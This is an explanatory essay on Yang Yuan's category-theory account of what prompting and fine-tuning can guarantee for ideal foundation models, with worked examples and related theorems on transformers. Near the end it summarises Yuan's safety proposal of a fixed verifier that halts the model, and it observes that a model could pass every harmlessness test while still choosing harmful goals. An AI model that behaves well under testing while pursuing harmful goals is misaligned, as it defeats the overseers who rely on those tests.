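# Yang Yuan's "On the Power of Foundation Models": a category-theory account of prompting and fine-tuning

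## The question Yuan asked in 2022 and the mathematics it needs

A foundation model is a neural network that its developers train once, on a very large unlabelled dataset, and then apply to many different tasks. Large language models are the best-known kind. In *On the Power of Foundation Models*, Yuan (2022) asked whether a foundation model could do everything if it were infinitely large and had infinitely many good data points, infinite computing power and a perfect training algorithm. He answers with category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects through the relations between them.

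Yuan, an associate professor, leads Tsinghua University's *Structural Intelligence* group with the Turing Award winner Andrew Chi-Chih Yao. The group works on category theory and AI. Yuan first posted *On the Power of Foundation Models* in 2022, and the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main venues, published it in 2023. He was still revising the paper in April 2026.

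Three bodies of theory usually deal with what neural networks can do, but Yuan's question assumes away the problem each one studies. Representation theory studies which functions a network can express, but this hardly matters here because the model is infinitely large. Optimisation theory studies whether training reaches a good solution, but Yuan assumes a perfect training algorithm. Generalisation theory studies whether good results on the training data carry over to new data, but Yuan assumes the model makes no errors on new cases of its training task. The remaining problem is whether success on that task carries over to a different one. In Yuan's example, nobody knows whether an image network with flawless pretraining can also trace the outlines of objects until somebody tries it.

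Yuan calls the infinities rhetorical. He assumes only that the model solves its training exercise perfectly, which he considers feasible for a small dataset of, say, 100,000 sentences. A toy example is therefore a fair test of his theorems. A perfect model might happen to be generally intelligent, but nothing useful follows from that possibility, so Yuan asks what solving the training exercise perfectly guarantees by itself.

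### Pretext tasks, prompting and fine-tuning

Yuan calls the training exercise the pretext task. It needs no human labels, because the right answers are already in the data. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and training lowers a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the token that came next. An image model might have to identify whether a picture has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Contrastive methods, also common for images, train the network to give two altered copies of one picture similar features, while keeping both away from the features of a different picture. Yuan interprets all these tasks as information about relations between data points, such as one sentence being the beginning of another, or one picture being a masked version of another.

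Downstream tasks are the tasks people apply the model to afterwards. The model's weights stay frozen at this stage, since retraining is expensive and most downstream tasks have few labelled examples. In prompting, the user places a task-specific input, the prompt, before the query, without training the model on the task. In fine-tuning, as Yuan uses the term, an engineer uses labelled data to train a small additional network on the frozen model's features. Elsewhere, "fine-tuning" often means changing the model's own weights.

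A second term, "prompt tuning", is more likely to mislead. Yuan uses it for prompting, but most other authors reserve it for a method that involves training, in which gradient descent adjusts a short run of vectors placed before the input. These vectors form a soft prompt and need not match any real token, whereas a hard prompt consists of real tokens. Yuan lists both kinds under "prompt tuning" when he surveys earlier work, but his theorem about prompts covers hard ones. He acknowledges in a remark that soft prompts may achieve more.

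### A category of seven strings

A small example illustrates the mathematics. It uses the seven strings of length 0 to 2 over the letters a and b: the empty string, written ε, and a, b, aa, ab, ba and bb. There is one arrow from X to Y whenever X is a prefix of Y, meaning that Y begins with X. Every string is a prefix of itself, and ε is a prefix of every string. There are 17 arrows in total, including seven from a string to itself.

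These strings and arrows form a category. A category consists of objects and, for every pair of objects X and Y, a set of arrows Hom(X, Y). An arrow from X to Y followed by an arrow from Y to Z must compose to an arrow from X to Z, and composing three or more arrows must give the same result however they are grouped. Every object also needs an identity arrow, which leaves any arrow it is composed with unchanged. Here composition works because a prefix of a prefix is a prefix. Hom(a, ab) has one element and Hom(a, ba) is empty. No pair of strings has more than one arrow in a given direction, which makes this category simpler than most.

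A functor from this category to sets assigns a set to every string and a function between the corresponding sets to every arrow. It must send identity arrows to identity functions and a composite arrow to the composite function. Yuan defines a downstream task as such a functor, whose set at X holds the solution for input X.

The most important functors come from the category itself. For example, the functor Hom(a, −) sends each string Y to the set Hom(a, Y). This set has one element when Y is a, aa or ab, and is empty for the other four strings. If a non-empty set counts as "yes", the functor corresponds to the task of deciding whether a string begins with a.

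Even this simple reading restricts which questions count as tasks. No function goes from a non-empty set to an empty one, so a functor that is non-empty at some string must be non-empty at every longer string that begins with it. "Is this string exactly a?" is therefore not a task, because a "yes" at a would force a "yes" at aa. Of the 128 ways to mark the seven strings yes or no, only 26 respect the arrows. The definition of a task rules out the other 102 before any theorem about prompts is applied.

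### Representable functors

A natural map from a functor F to a functor G is a way of comparing the two. It consists of a function from F(X) to G(X) for every object X. For every arrow, applying F's version of the arrow and then crossing to G must give the same result as crossing first and then applying G's version. If all the functions are reversible, the natural map is a natural isomorphism, and category theorists treat the two functors as the same.

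Two functors can have sets of equal size at every string without being naturally isomorphic. Let F and G both have two elements at a, two at aa, one at ab and none elsewhere. Suppose that along the arrow from a to aa, F sends its two elements to different elements, while G sends both to the same element. Then no natural isomorphism exists, because it would have to match a function that keeps elements distinct with one that merges them. If neither functor has more than one element at any string, equal sizes are enough, because only one function is possible along each arrow.

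A functor is representable if it is naturally isomorphic to Hom(P, −) for some object P, called its representative. The seven strings give seven such functors. The table shows how many elements each functor has at each string, and its last row adds another functor, D.

| Functor | ε | a | b | aa | ab | ba | bb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hom(ε, −) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hom(a, −) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
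| Hom(b, −) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hom(aa, −) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hom(ab, −) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hom(ba, −) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hom(bb, −) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

D has one element at aa, one at bb and none elsewhere, which corresponds to asking whether the string is a doubled letter. It is a functor, since nothing in the category is longer than aa or bb. But it is not representable, because no single prefix has exactly those two strings as its extensions. The only prefix they share is ε, which is also a prefix of the other five strings. Of the 26 yes-or-no patterns that are functors, 7 are representable and 19 are not. A functor with two elements at any string is not representable either, since no Hom set here has more than one element.

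### The Yoneda lemma

Yuan's argument relies on the Yoneda lemma. The lemma states that, for any object X and any functor T from the category to sets, the natural maps from the representable functor Hom(X, −) to T correspond one to one with the elements of T(X).

Counting the natural maps in the example confirms this. Let K be the functor that assigns the set {0, 1} to every string and the identity map to every arrow. A natural map from Hom(a, −) to K involves no choice at the four strings where Hom(a, −) is empty. At each of a, aa and ab, Hom(a, −) has one element, which can go to 0 or 1, so there are eight combinations. Because K leaves 0 and 1 unchanged along the arrows from a to aa and from a to ab, compatibility requires the choices at aa and ab to match the choice at a. This leaves two natural maps, one for each element of K(a).

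The general proof works the same way. Hom(X, X) contains the identity arrow of X, and once a natural map sends that arrow to an element of T(X), compatibility determines the rest of the map. Any element of T(X) can be chosen. With D in place of K, the count is zero, as expected, because D(a) is empty and the one element of Hom(a, a) cannot be sent to anything.

If T is itself Hom(Y, −), the lemma matches natural maps from Hom(X, −) to Hom(Y, −) one-to-one with arrows from Y to X. Two objects with naturally isomorphic Hom functors are therefore isomorphic. This means that an object's arrows to all the others determine it up to isomorphism.

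Yuan treats the lemma as a method for solving tasks. T(X) is the solution to task T on input X, and the lemma recovers it from the functor Hom(X, −) and the task T. A frozen model can supply Hom(X, −). However, a prompt P reaches the model as Hom(P, −), which equals T only if T is representable, so the prompting theorem requires T to be representable.

The 2023 text uses Hom(−, X), the arrows into X, but Yuan switched to arrows out of X in the latest revision. In the example, Hom(−, ab) has one element at each of ε, a and ab, the prefixes of ab. Everything above also holds in the 2023 convention with the arrows reversed, but that convention suits language badly, because a prompt P comes first and the rest of the text follows, as in Hom(P, −).

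### Kernel methods and a category of English

Describing a thing by its relations to everything else was already familiar in machine learning. Kernel methods start from a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two data points are. For example, if the data points are 0, 1 and 2 on a line and similarity falls off along a bell curve, the similarities of 0 to the three points are 1, 0.61 and 0.14, while those of 1 are 0.61, 1 and 0.61. Each point has its own list. In the full theory, the list becomes a function k(x, −) in a space of functions called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. The space is called "reproducing" because the inner product of k(x, −) with any function f in the space equals f(x).

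The kernel property clearly resembles the Yoneda lemma, since in both cases pairing the description of x with f returns the value of f at x. Yuan presents his framework as a generalisation that replaces numbers with sets. He argues that a single number is enough for methods such as SimCLR, a contrastive method for images that relates two pictures by their degree of similarity, but that relations between texts can hold more than one number can express. The comparison works better as a guide than as a derivation. The 2023 text obtains the kernel property by "applying the Yoneda Lemma", whereas the latest revision obtains it only "by analogy".

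The closest precedent Yuan names is *An enriched category theory of language* (2021), published in *La Matematica* in 2022. In it, Bradley, Terilla and Vlassopoulos wanted to explain how a system that learns only which texts continue which others could pick up meaning. Their first category has texts as objects and an arrow from x to y whenever y contains x anywhere, not just at the start. On the seven strings, this rule would add two arrows, from b to ab and from a to ba. They propose Hom(x, −) as a first approximation to the meaning of x. The meaning of "red" is then the collection of all expressions that contain it, such as "red firetruck" and "red herring".

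That leaves out how often people use each expression, so the full version by Bradley and colleagues puts a probability on every arrow. In their example, "red" extends to "red firetruck" with probability 0.02 and to "red idea" with probability 0.00001. A category with numbers in place of Hom sets is an enriched category, and they prove a Yoneda lemma for it too.

Bradley and colleagues also use functors like D. To express "red or blue", they combine Hom(red, −) and Hom(blue, −) into a functor with one element at texts that contain only one of the words and two elements at texts that contain both. No single text represents this functor. They therefore move from the category of texts to the larger category of functors, where meanings combine under "and", "or" and "implies". There, "red" implies "blue" in the context of "French flag" if every text containing "French flag" and "red" also contains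 "blue". In Yuan's account, a functor that no single text represents is a task that no hard prompt can solve.

Mahadevan (2025), in *A Rose by Any Other Name Would Smell as Sweet*, objects that categories of this kind do not treat paraphrases as equivalent. "Charles Darwin wrote" and "Charles Darwin is the author of" mean the same thing, but they are different objects with no isomorphism between them. The same problem arises in the prefix category, where two different strings are never isomorphic because they cannot each be a prefix of the other.

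## The 2023 theorems on prompting, fine-tuning and text-to-image models

Whether two paraphrases are isomorphic depends on which arrows the category has. In the 2023 text, Yuan uses the pretext task to define them. The objects are the data points, and Hom(X, Y) records how the pretext task relates X to Y. For a masked image model, the objects include both masked and whole images, and there is an arrow from X to Y if X is a masked version of Y. For a contrastive method, Hom(X, Y) is a number proportional to the probability of sampling X and Y as a pair during training. For a language model, there is an arrow from X to Y if Y continues X by one word. Adding the identity arrows and longer continuations that a category also needs gives the prefix relation of the seven strings.

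The one-word rule ignores probabilities, so Yuan also sketches a fuller version in which each object is a probability distribution over sentences of up to N words. An arrow goes from each distribution to its "canonical successor", the distribution produced by dropping the first word and adding a likely next one. His main theorems apply to any category, so they do not depend on which version is used.

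### Ideal models and tasks

A trained network turns each data point X into a feature f(X), usually a list of numbers. Yuan calls the model ideal if a single function k, chosen without seeing the data, recovers every Hom set from the features, so that k(f(X), f(Y)) = Hom(X, Y) for all X and Y. In SimCLR, for example, k is a Gaussian kernel, a bell curve in the distance between two features. A model that has merely memorised every arrow also counts as ideal. Yuan accepts this because he expects pretext tasks to be so difficult that even memorisation would make a model powerful.

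Under this definition, even a model that returns each of the seven strings unchanged is ideal, because a fixed rule can check whether one string is a prefix of another without using any data. Real text is harder because its arrows should carry probabilities, which no rule chosen in advance could supply.

Yuan works with a particular ideal model, the Yoneda embedding. In the later convention, its feature for X is the functor Hom(X, −). On the seven strings, the feature of a is the row for Hom(a, −) in the table above. By the Yoneda lemma, the natural maps between two features correspond one-to-one to the arrows between the two objects, so a fixed function can recover every Hom set from the features.

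Yuan also argues that the Yoneda embedding is the weakest ideal model. Since the fixed rule k contains no information about the data, the features of any ideal model must contain all the arrows, and the features of the Yoneda embedding contain nothing else. This argument is informal, and the string-copying model is a difficult case for it because k computes all the arrows there.

Yuan considers the weakest ideal model because he is asking what perfect pretraining guarantees. If that model can solve a task, every other ideal model should be able to solve it too. If it cannot, some other model might still solve it, perhaps because of its architecture. "Cannot" in Yuan's theorems therefore means only that pretraining does not guarantee the ability to solve the task.

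A model solves a task T if its output is isomorphic to T(X) for every input X, so a single wrong answer counts as failure. But the standard is lenient about which answers are right, since any two sets with the same number of elements are isomorphic. Yuan defends this leniency by arguing that neural networks can easily learn to convert one isomorphic object into another. He cites rectified flow, a technique that learns to turn random noise into images.

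### The prompting theorem

Yuan's first theorem is that the Yoneda embedding can solve a task T with a prompt if and only if T is representable. The best prompt is then the representative of T.

In the proof, the user chooses a prompt P, and the frozen model computes the features Hom(P, −) for the prompt and Hom(X, −) for the query X. The fixed function then returns the natural maps from the query's feature to the prompt's feature. By the Yoneda lemma, these maps would give the correct answer if the task T could replace the prompt's feature, but that feature must come from an object in the category.

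If T is representable, with representative P, then using P as the prompt gives a set isomorphic to T(X) for every query X. If T is not representable, no prompt has a feature naturally isomorphic to T. Yuan concludes that for any prompt P there is some query Y where Hom(P, Y) and T(Y) differ, so the model fails on Y. That conclusion may not follow when two objects have several arrows between them, but it does hold for the seven strings.

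The task of recognising strings that begin with a has the representative a. With a as the prompt, the comparison correctly returns one element for the query ab and none for ba. The doubled-letter task D has no representative, so all seven prompts fail by Yuan's standard. The prompt aa gives the right answer for six of the seven strings, failing only at bb, and the prompt bb fails only at aa. The other five prompts do worse.

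The limit on prompting follows almost directly from this definition. An ideal model comes with a function that returns Hom(P, X) when given the features of P and X. If prompting means applying that function, a prompt P can solve only the task Hom(P, −), up to isomorphism. Functors of this kind are, by definition, the representable functors. The Yoneda lemma explains why comparing features this way would work if T could be used directly as an input, but the limit comes from the choice of comparison. The limit also means that there can never be more solvable tasks than objects, so a category of seven strings has at most seven.

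Different strings have different features, so a different fixed rule could read the answer to D directly from the query's feature. The theorem therefore depends on the premise that a prompted model only compares two separately computed features, using the relation it learned in pretraining. Yuan describes the query as following the prompt, as it does in ordinary use, where a language model processes the two together as a single text. Nothing in the theorem supports the idea that this joint processing amounts to a comparison of Hom functors.

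Soft prompts partly overcome the limit, and Yuan remarks that the gain depends on how expressive the feature space is. In the best case within his framework, a soft prompt could be any functor, so an engineer could choose T itself, and the Yoneda lemma would make the comparison correct for every query. With D as the soft prompt, there is one natural map from Hom(aa, −) to D, one from Hom(bb, −), and none from the features of the other five strings, so all seven answers are correct.

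### A network that recognises rotations

Yuan applies the theorem to an image model that has learned only to tell apart the four rotations of a picture. He derives the corollary that prompting cannot make such a model classify pictures or mark the region each object occupies (segmentation).

In this category, each picture has arrows only to its own four rotated versions, counting the unrotated one. A picture P used as a prompt can therefore only determine whether the query is a rotated copy of P. To recognise cats, a user would need one photograph whose rotations include every picture of a cat. Yuan argues more briefly that each Hom functor contains exactly four arrows and that classification and segmentation are "clearly" not representable.

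The corollary seems at odds with the experiments that introduced this pretext task. In *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations*, Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis (2018) trained convolutional networks to identify the four rotations, then tested the networks' features on other tasks. They reasoned that a network can hardly tell whether a picture is upside down without recognising what is in it. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, they froze the first two blocks of a rotation-trained network and trained a third block with labels. The resulting network classified 91.16 per cent of the test pictures correctly. The same architecture reached 92.80 per cent when trained entirely with labels, and 72.50 per cent when the first two blocks were frozen with random weights.

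Segmentation also improved, but by less. Gidaris and colleagues measured the overlap between predicted and true regions in the PASCAL VOC 2012 pictures, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Rotation pretraining scored 39.1, against 48.0 for pretraining with labels. Networks that started from random weights scored 19.8 or 32.6, depending on how their designers scaled the weights.

Yuan replies that, by his definition, a model solves a task only if its output is correct for every input. This is consistent, but a network trained with labels that is right 92.80 per cent of the time also fails that standard, so the standard cannot explain what is wrong with rotation as a pretext task. Yuan adds that the theorem concerns the weakest ideal model, whereas a real network has built-in prior knowledge, such as convolutional layers that suit images. He considers such knowledge too noisy to rely on for solving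 a task completely.

A simpler answer is that Gidaris and colleagues never used prompts. Their network takes one picture and returns four probabilities, so it has no place for a prompt. Every result above comes from training additional layers with labels, and in the segmentation test they retrained the whole network. The CIFAR-10 test with frozen blocks is still fine-tuning in Yuan's sense, and his second theorem does not limit fine-tuning.

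One measurement by Gidaris and colleagues fits Yuan's view of pretext tasks better than his reply does. In a network with four blocks, a classifier reached 89.06 per cent accuracy on features from the second block, 86.21 per cent on those from the third, and only 61.73 per cent on those from the fourth, which is next to the rotation output. Gidaris and colleagues assume that later features become more specific to rotation. If so, the useful knowledge about objects was a by-product of learning the pretext task with this architecture, and the definition of an ideal model does not guarantee such by-products. Yuan later reworded the corollary as a statement about guarantees.

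### The fine-tuning theorem

For fine-tuning, Yuan proves that the Yoneda embedding can solve any task "given enough resources". The proof uses the Yoneda extension, a textbook result that extends a functor on the category to a functor on the features.

In machine-learning terms, the extension is a head, the extra network used in fine-tuning. The head for a task T takes a feature A and returns the set of natural maps from A to T. When A is Hom(X, −), the feature of an input X, the Yoneda lemma matches those maps with the elements of T(X), so the head gives the correct answer. Prompting fails for a task like D because no prompt can put D into the comparison, but in fine-tuning D is part of the head. The calculation is the same as for the unrestricted soft prompt, and all seven answers are correct again.

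Yuan's example of a task that fine-tuning can solve and prompting cannot is giving every picture the same output. This limit on prompting holds for rotations, where no picture is related to all the others, but not in every category. In the category of seven strings, the empty string ε is a prefix of every string, so the prompt ε gives every string the same one-element answer.

The theorem's construction of the head for T requires already knowing T. In practice the head must learn T from labelled examples, and Yuan assumes enough data, enough computing power and a head that learns the extension perfectly. He does not estimate how many labels the head needs or how large it must be, and he does not show that training would produce such a head. He calls the theorem a "raw upper bound" and notes that real fine-tuning usually involves a small network. He sees the theorem as pointing to a future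 possibility, because it implies that the features keep all the information in the category.

Yuan also concludes that a more informative pretext task gives the category more structure and so makes fine-tuning more powerful. This does not follow from the theorem. If the seven strings have no arrows except identities, as if pretraining had taught the model nothing about how they are related, all 128 yes-or-no patterns are functors, and the theorem provides a head for each. Adding the prefix arrows reduces the number of tasks the theorem covers to 26.

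The arrows could reduce the number of labels needed. A "no" at ab implies a "no" at a and at ε, and a "no" at ba implies one at b. The four labels for aa, ab, ba and bb are therefore enough to determine D. Without the arrows, all seven strings need labels. Yuan makes a similar point about supervised learning, observing that structure in a category can make a functor learnable from a few samples. His fine-tuning theorem does not measure this reduction in labels.

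The restriction to functors can also exclude questions the model can answer. In the rotation category, an upright picture has an arrow to its upside-down copy, so a "yes" for the first forces a "yes" for the second. "Is this picture upright?" therefore doesn't count as a task on the yes-or-no reading, even though answering it is part of what the network learned to do.

### From text to images

Yuan's third theorem concerns two categories, such as captions and images, each with its own ideal model. He assumes that the two categories are consistent, so that if captions can describe a chair as white, red or blue, there are pictures to match. He calls the result a generalisation theorem because he uses it to explain how a model can produce images that were not in its training data.

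The theorem relies on two definitions. A full embedding F from a category C to a category B sends different objects to different objects and matches the arrows from X to Y one-to-one with the arrows from F(X) to F(Y). B therefore contains an exact copy of C's objects and the relations between them. A feature-aligned functor turns the feature of X in C into the feature of F(X) in B, up to isomorphism. For captions and images, it would turn the feature of each caption into the feature of its picture.

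Given both, Yuan shows that the translated features preserve all the relations in C. The proof has three steps. The arrows from X to Y match those from F(X) to F(Y) because F is a full embedding. Those arrows match the natural maps between the features of F(X) and F(Y) by the Yoneda lemma. These features are isomorphic to the translated features of X and Y by alignment. If the image model is also invertible, meaning that a picture can be recovered from its feature, then the translated feature of a caption X yields the picture F(X).

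Yuan's theorem relies mostly on the assumption of alignment, which means that every object in C is already paired correctly, including captions that never appeared in training. A stronger theorem would have to prove that the training pairs and the relations between objects determine the remaining pairs. Whether they do depends on which pairs are known. Suppose the captions are the seven strings of length at most two over a and b, and the pictures are the seven such strings over c and d, both with prefix arrows. There are eight full embeddings from the captions to the pictures. If training reveals only that a goes with c and b with d, four embeddings remain, and aa could go with either cc or cd. If it reveals instead that aa goes with cc and ba with dc, the arrows determine the other five pairs.

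The full embedding is a strong assumption too. It requires non-isomorphic captions to have non-isomorphic pictures. Under the prefix relation, "a sofa" and "a couch" are not isomorphic (Mahadevan's complaint about paraphrases), so they could not share a picture.

Yuan applies the theorem to CLIP, an OpenAI model with a text encoder and an image encoder. During training, CLIP learns to pick out the N correct pairs from the N × N possible ones in a batch of N captions and N images. Yuan concludes that if CLIP learns a feature-aligned functor, it can create images that a caption can describe but that were not in the training set. He uses this to explain why "CLIP can draw images like 'avocado chair'".

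CLIP does not generate images, however. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Tell Me a Picture*, the avocado-shaped armchair came from DALL·E, a separate model that OpenAI presented at the same time. DALL·E is a transformer that generates an image token by token from a text prompt, without translating between the features of two encoders. The armchair is good evidence that a model can combine familiar concepts in new pictures, but it does not support this explanation of how. In his latest revision, Yuan claims only that CLIP can represent such images.

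DALL-E 2 fits the theorem more closely. Yuan describes it as CLIP combined with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. He argues that the generator is necessary even though CLIP already matches captions with images, because "a photo of dog" matches millions of pictures. He therefore makes each object on the image side a probability distribution over images. CLIP then maps a caption to a distribution, and the diffusion model samples an image from it.

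In the actual system, a separate network called the prior does part of the job that Yuan gives to CLIP. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022) explains that the prior turns a caption into a CLIP image feature, and a decoder turns that feature into a picture. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, gives the formula p(x | y) = p(x | z, y) · p(z | y), where y is the caption, z the image feature and x the picture. The prior supplies p(z | y) and resembles the feature-aligned functor, while the decoder resembles the inverse of the image model. Both are probabilistic, so one caption can lead to many features and one feature to many pictures. The decoder can also work without the prior by taking CLIP's text feature as if it were an image feature, which is closer to Yuan's account.

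Yuan also applies the theorem along a chain of categories, so that a model can connect the first to the last even when direct training pairs between them are scarce. His example is multilingual CLIP. *Cross-lingual and Multilingual CLIP* (2022) describes how to train text encoders for other languages on machine translations of English text, without image data, so that English connects those languages to pictures.

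## How theorists used the paper, and what others have since proved about prompts

Yuan built on these theorems in two further papers from 2023, which keep his definition of a task as a functor and make more use of functors that no single object represents.

### Concepts without names

*Succinct Representations for Concepts* (Yuan, 2023) starts from the problem that chatbots tend to give false answers that look accurate. A model would prove that it fully understood "dog" by passing every possible test involving dogs, but nobody can run every test. Yuan therefore looks for ways to break a concept into simpler ones that can replace it in any task. For example, "wall clock" becomes "clock that can be put on the wall", because buying one amounts to buying the other.

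A concept in this paper is a functor, and it need not have a name in the language. The doubled-letter task D is a nameless concept in the category of seven strings, but two strings are enough to build it, by joining Hom(aa, −) and Hom(bb, −). Category theorists call such constructions limits. Yuan compares one type of limit to a definition and another to generalising from examples. His example is dynamic programming, which people can learn as "break a problem into sub-problems and solve them recursively", or from its varieties, such as dynamic programming on arrays and on graphs.

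Limits also suggest a way around the prompting theorem. A user can try D with the prompt aa, then with bb, and accept a "yes" from either. This method solves all 26 yes-or-no tasks on the seven strings with at most four prompts each, but the user has to supply part of the solution by knowing which prompts to combine.

Yuan proposes finding the parts of a concept by asking the model itself, with prompts such as "Please define A". His main theorem is that a model precisely understands a concept if every step of the resulting breakdown is correct. He assumes that the model already understands the simplest concepts in the breakdown. Each step must still be checked, and Yuan suggests using a person or a well-trained model to do this. He gives algorithms but no experiments.

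Yuan's definition of a basic concept also needs repair. He calls a named concept basic if it is not the limit of any diagram of objects. But every object is the limit of the diagram that contains only that object, so on a literal reading no concept is basic.

### A design for general intelligence

In *A Categorical Framework of General Intelligence*, Yuan (2023) describes an agent with four parts. A sensor takes in signals, a "world category" holds what the agent understands about the world, a planner chooses what to do, and an actor does it. The world category represents each thing by its relations to other things, as in the Yoneda lemma, and changes over time.

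Yuan represents a situation as a limit of the objects in it. His example is a robot that teaches machine learning to twenty students with a mathematical background. To decide how to teach, the robot can consider the situation as a whole, or it can work out how robots should teach, how to teach mathematicians, how to teach machine learning and how to teach in a classroom, then combine the answers. Yuan proves that both methods give the same result. The proof uses a standard property of limits and assumes that the situation contains nothing beyond the listed objects and their relations.

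The agent can also be an object in its own world category. Yuan calls the functor for this object the self-state, and he measures self-state awareness as the share of tests about itself that the agent passes. One test might check whether a model called Sydney knows its name. He argues that ChatGPT will have a self-state, because learning to describe nearly everything in language seems to require learning its own relations to other things. He declines to say whether a self-state amounts to self-consciousness. The score depends heavily on the choice of tests. For example, a person with an undetected kidney stone would fail a question about it.

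Yuan builds a safety proposal on the self-state:

1. Developers keep training the model to regard itself as a "harmless robot for human happiness".
2. The model uses a function to work out, from this self-image, what goal it should have in the current task.
3. The planner chooses actions that serve the goal.
4. A verifier with fixed parameters checks each step against the self-image and halts the model if something is wrong.

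Yuan uses category theory to define the self-state but does not construct the function in the second step, on which the proposal depends. No theorem in the paper rules out a model that passes every test about being a harmless robot and still chooses harmful goals.

### The paper's place in the surveys

Two surveys of category theory in machine learning appeared after Yuan's theorems, and neither cites *On the Power of Foundation Models*. *Category-Theoretical and Topos-Theoretical Frameworks in Machine Learning* (Jia, Peng and colleagues, 2024) lists 159 references, including work on the language category of Bradley and colleagues and several papers by Mahadevan. *Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning* (Crescenzi, 2024) concentrates on deep learning.

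These omissions are not evidence that the surveyors rejected Yuan's argument. Crescenzi writes that his thesis covers only a small part of the available research, and both surveys deal mainly with other questions. Jia and colleagues divide their field into gradient-based learning, probability, invariance and topos theory, a more advanced branch of category theory. Much of the work in both surveys uses categories to describe how networks are built and trained, whereas Yuan assumes a trained model and asks which tasks it can solve. For example, one construction in these surveys treats a network layer as an arrow with adjustable parameters, and another pairs each forward computation with the backward computation that updates those parameters.

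Crescenzi ends by asking whether putting a subject into categorical terms yields any new insight, a question that applies equally to Yuan. For deep learning he answers yes, partly because experiments show that learning functors can preserve what a network can express while using fewer parameters. For prompting, the natural comparison is with theorems about transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

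Those theorems mostly belong to the traditions Yuan set aside. *A Theoretical Survey on Foundation Models* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) groups the theory of foundation models into generalisation, expressive power and behaviour during training. It describes the goal of a foundation model as approximating the answers people would consider ideal. Theorists who take this approach measure how far a network falls short of that goal, whereas Yuan's definition allows only success or failure.

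### What a transformer does with a prompt

Yuan's latest revision makes it easier to compare his theorem with a real language model, because it builds the category from the model's internal states. Each object is the model's state after reading some text, so two texts that leave the model in the same state give the same object. There is one arrow from X to Y if appending tokens can take the model from state X to state Y, and its label gives the probabilities of everything that might follow Y.

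Every Hom set in this category therefore has one element or none. The labels don't affect which tasks the model can solve, because Yuan compares answers only up to isomorphism. Under the prompting theorem, a prompt P and a query X determine only whether the model can get from P to X by reading more tokens.

Ordinary prompting works differently, because a language model processes the prompt and the query as one text. With the prompt "Translate into French:" and the query "cheese", the theorem concerns only whether the state after "cheese" alone continues the state after the prompt. Using the combined text as the query would not help, because every combined text continues its own prompt, so the answer would always be yes.

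Yuan's construction contains the two operations needed to describe ordinary prompting. One takes the model from its state after P to its state after P followed by X, and the other turns that state into probabilities for the next token. Yuan uses both to define the category, but uses neither to produce the answer in the prompting theorem.

This difference matters even for the seven strings. A frozen program could read a prompt of seven letters as a list of answers, with a for "yes" and b for "no", in the order ε, a, b, aa, ab, ba, bb. With the prompt bbbabba, the program outputs "yes" only for aa and bb, so it solves D. With babbbbb, it outputs "yes" only for a, which is not a task in the prefix category. The same program can produce all 128 patterns with hard prompts and no retraining.

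Qiu and colleagues (2025) proved a far more general result of this kind in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*. They showed that a single transformer of finite size can compute any computable function if it receives the right prompt. The prompt acts as a program, which the transformer runs by writing out intermediate steps. The theorem shows that the transformer design does not restrict hard prompts to representable tasks. Because Qiu and colleagues chose the weights for this purpose, it does not show that ordinary pretraining produces such weights.

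### Soft prompts as lookup tables

Theorems about soft prompts follow a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues (2023) started this line of work with *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*. *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers* (Hu and colleagues, 2025) then showed that a transformer with one attention layer and one attention head is enough. For any permitted error, there is such a transformer that soft prompts can steer to approximate any Lipschitz function from sequences to sequences. A Lipschitz function is one whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input.

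Attention is the step in which a transformer mixes information from different tokens. Each token receives a positive score, and its weight is its share of the total. If a query has two tokens with scores of 4 and 1, their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Adding a soft prompt vector with a score of 5 changes these weights to 0.4 and 0.1, and the vector receives the remaining 0.5. The first token still has four times the weight of the second, and this would be true for any prompt score.

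Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) identified this as a general limit in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* A prompt can only add something to an attention layer's output and cannot change how the layer divides its attention among the query's own tokens. If a task requires a given layer to ignore the first token and attend to the second, no soft prompt can make it do so, although fine-tuning the layer's weights could.

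If the model's weights suit it, a long soft prompt can still work as a lookup table, in which each query gives by far the highest score to the vector that holds its answer. The query's own tokens keep their attention weights relative to one another, but those weights become so small that they hardly matter. Seven vectors would be enough for any task on the seven strings.

Lookup tables become enormous when the inputs are continuous. Suppose a query consists of L vectors with d coordinates each, and the table divides the range of every coordinate into ten intervals. The table needs 10^(dL) entries, which is a million when d is 2 and L is 3. In a similar result, Hu and colleagues proved that for a transformer with one layer and one head to memorise any dataset, the number of soft prompt vectors must grow exponentially with dL. The number also grows as the permitted error shrinks.

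Yuan's framework does not account for prompt length. His remark about soft prompts gives no way to calculate how long a real one would have to be.

### How much information a prompt can carry

Some limits hold for any frozen model. If a model's output depends only on the prompt and the query, the model can have no more distinct behaviours than there are prompts.

The same count gives a minimum length for hard prompts. There are 127 strings of up to six letters over a and b, one too few for the 128 patterns on the seven strings. Any frozen system that can produce all 128 patterns therefore needs at least one prompt of seven letters or more, so none can have a shorter maximum prompt length than the list-reading program. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a system that could assign every combination of yes-or-no labels to 1,000 queries would need some prompts of at least 65 tokens.

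Most useful tasks have far more structure than an arbitrary list of labels, and a short instruction can select a task that the model has already learned. "Translate into French" is a few tokens long and applies to an unlimited number of sentences. The count limits how many tasks short prompts can select between, but not how complicated each task can be.

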